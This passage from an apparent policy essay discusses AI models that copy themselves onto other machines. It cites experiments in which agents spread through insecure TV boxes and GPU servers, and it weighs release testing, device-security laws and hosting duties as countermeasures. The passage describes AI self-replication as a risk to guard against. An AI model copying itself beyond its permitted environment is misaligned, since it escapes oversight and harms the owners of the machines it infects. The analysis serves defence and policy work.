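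Palisade's results suggest this period can be short. Qwen3.6-27B, a small public model, succeeded far more often than Claude Opus 4, which had been one of the best closed models a year earlier. The comparison is imperfect because Opus had to install a larger model and the two agents used different harnesses.

Being ahead also matters less for self-copying than for some other dangers. In a cyberattack on a well-defended company, a stronger defender may keep a weaker attacker out. A worm on television boxes needs only enough skill to infect devices that nobody is defending, and better models elsewhere do not raise that requirement. The argument in Pilz et al. is therefore a good reason to watch frontier developers for early warnings, but those warnings are of little use unless someone then makes the weak devices harder to infect.

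### Rules for releases, devices and hosts

One way to cover small models is to test what they can do before their developers release the weights. Renting an A100 for fifty one-hour attempts like Palisade's would cost $50 to $100, compared with millions of dollars to train the model. A regulator could use the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ operations to decide which models need the test. This would follow Heim and Koessler's idea of a filter, but with a much lower threshold.

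Deciding how to act on a test result is harder. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in a third of its runs on prepared targets, but AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. A ban on releasing such models would deprive many legitimate users of them because of what a few people might do. A test also measures a model with only one harness at one time. Notes from earlier copies can make the same weights more effective later, as in Anthropic's set-up experiment, and by then the developer cannot recall the weights.

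A useful release test would include the model's 4-bit version, which is the most likely to spread, and would let the agent keep notes. After a poor result, the developer could delay releasing the weights, offer the model only through its own service in the meantime, and warn the makers of vulnerable devices. This would work only for developers who cooperate or need access to a regulated market. The EU can restrict a model's sale in Europe, but people elsewhere could still download it.

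Rules on device security don't require regulators to assess models. Since April 2024, the United Kingdom has banned default passwords that are the same on every unit of a connected consumer product. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, goes further by requiring products with digital elements to have secure default settings and receive security updates, with most duties starting on December 11, 2027. A television box with an open debugging port, like the emulated devices in Anthropic's spreading experiment, would be hard to reconcile with those requirements.

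These rules would be worthwhile even if small models never became able to copy themselves, because Kimwolf and Mirai spread through the same weaknesses. The rules' main limitation is that they would take years to have their full effect. If boxes last five years and every new one is secure from the end of 2027, the last vulnerable ones will remain in use until late 2032. Makers of off-brand boxes may also ignore European law, so much would depend on whether authorities could stop importers and online shops from selling them.

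The remaining proposals would place duties on the companies that host models or computers. Public model libraries are well placed to notice a worm downloading its weights, but the AI Act does not hold them responsible for the models they store. In an example from the European Commission, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository remains its provider. A narrow duty to report sudden, unexplained surges in downloads would fill this gap without requiring libraries to judge every file they store. This duty would not stop copies that send their weights directly to one another.

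Operators of GPU servers could do more, because they control the machine and its connection. The EU's NIS2 directive already requires cloud companies and data centres to manage security risks and report significant incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. A duty to limit outgoing data and look for unexpected inference software would address Palisade's chain and the GPU hosts of the Toronto worm. It would help less against a 4-bit 27B model, which can run in a home, where the internet provider is the only company with any control over the connection.
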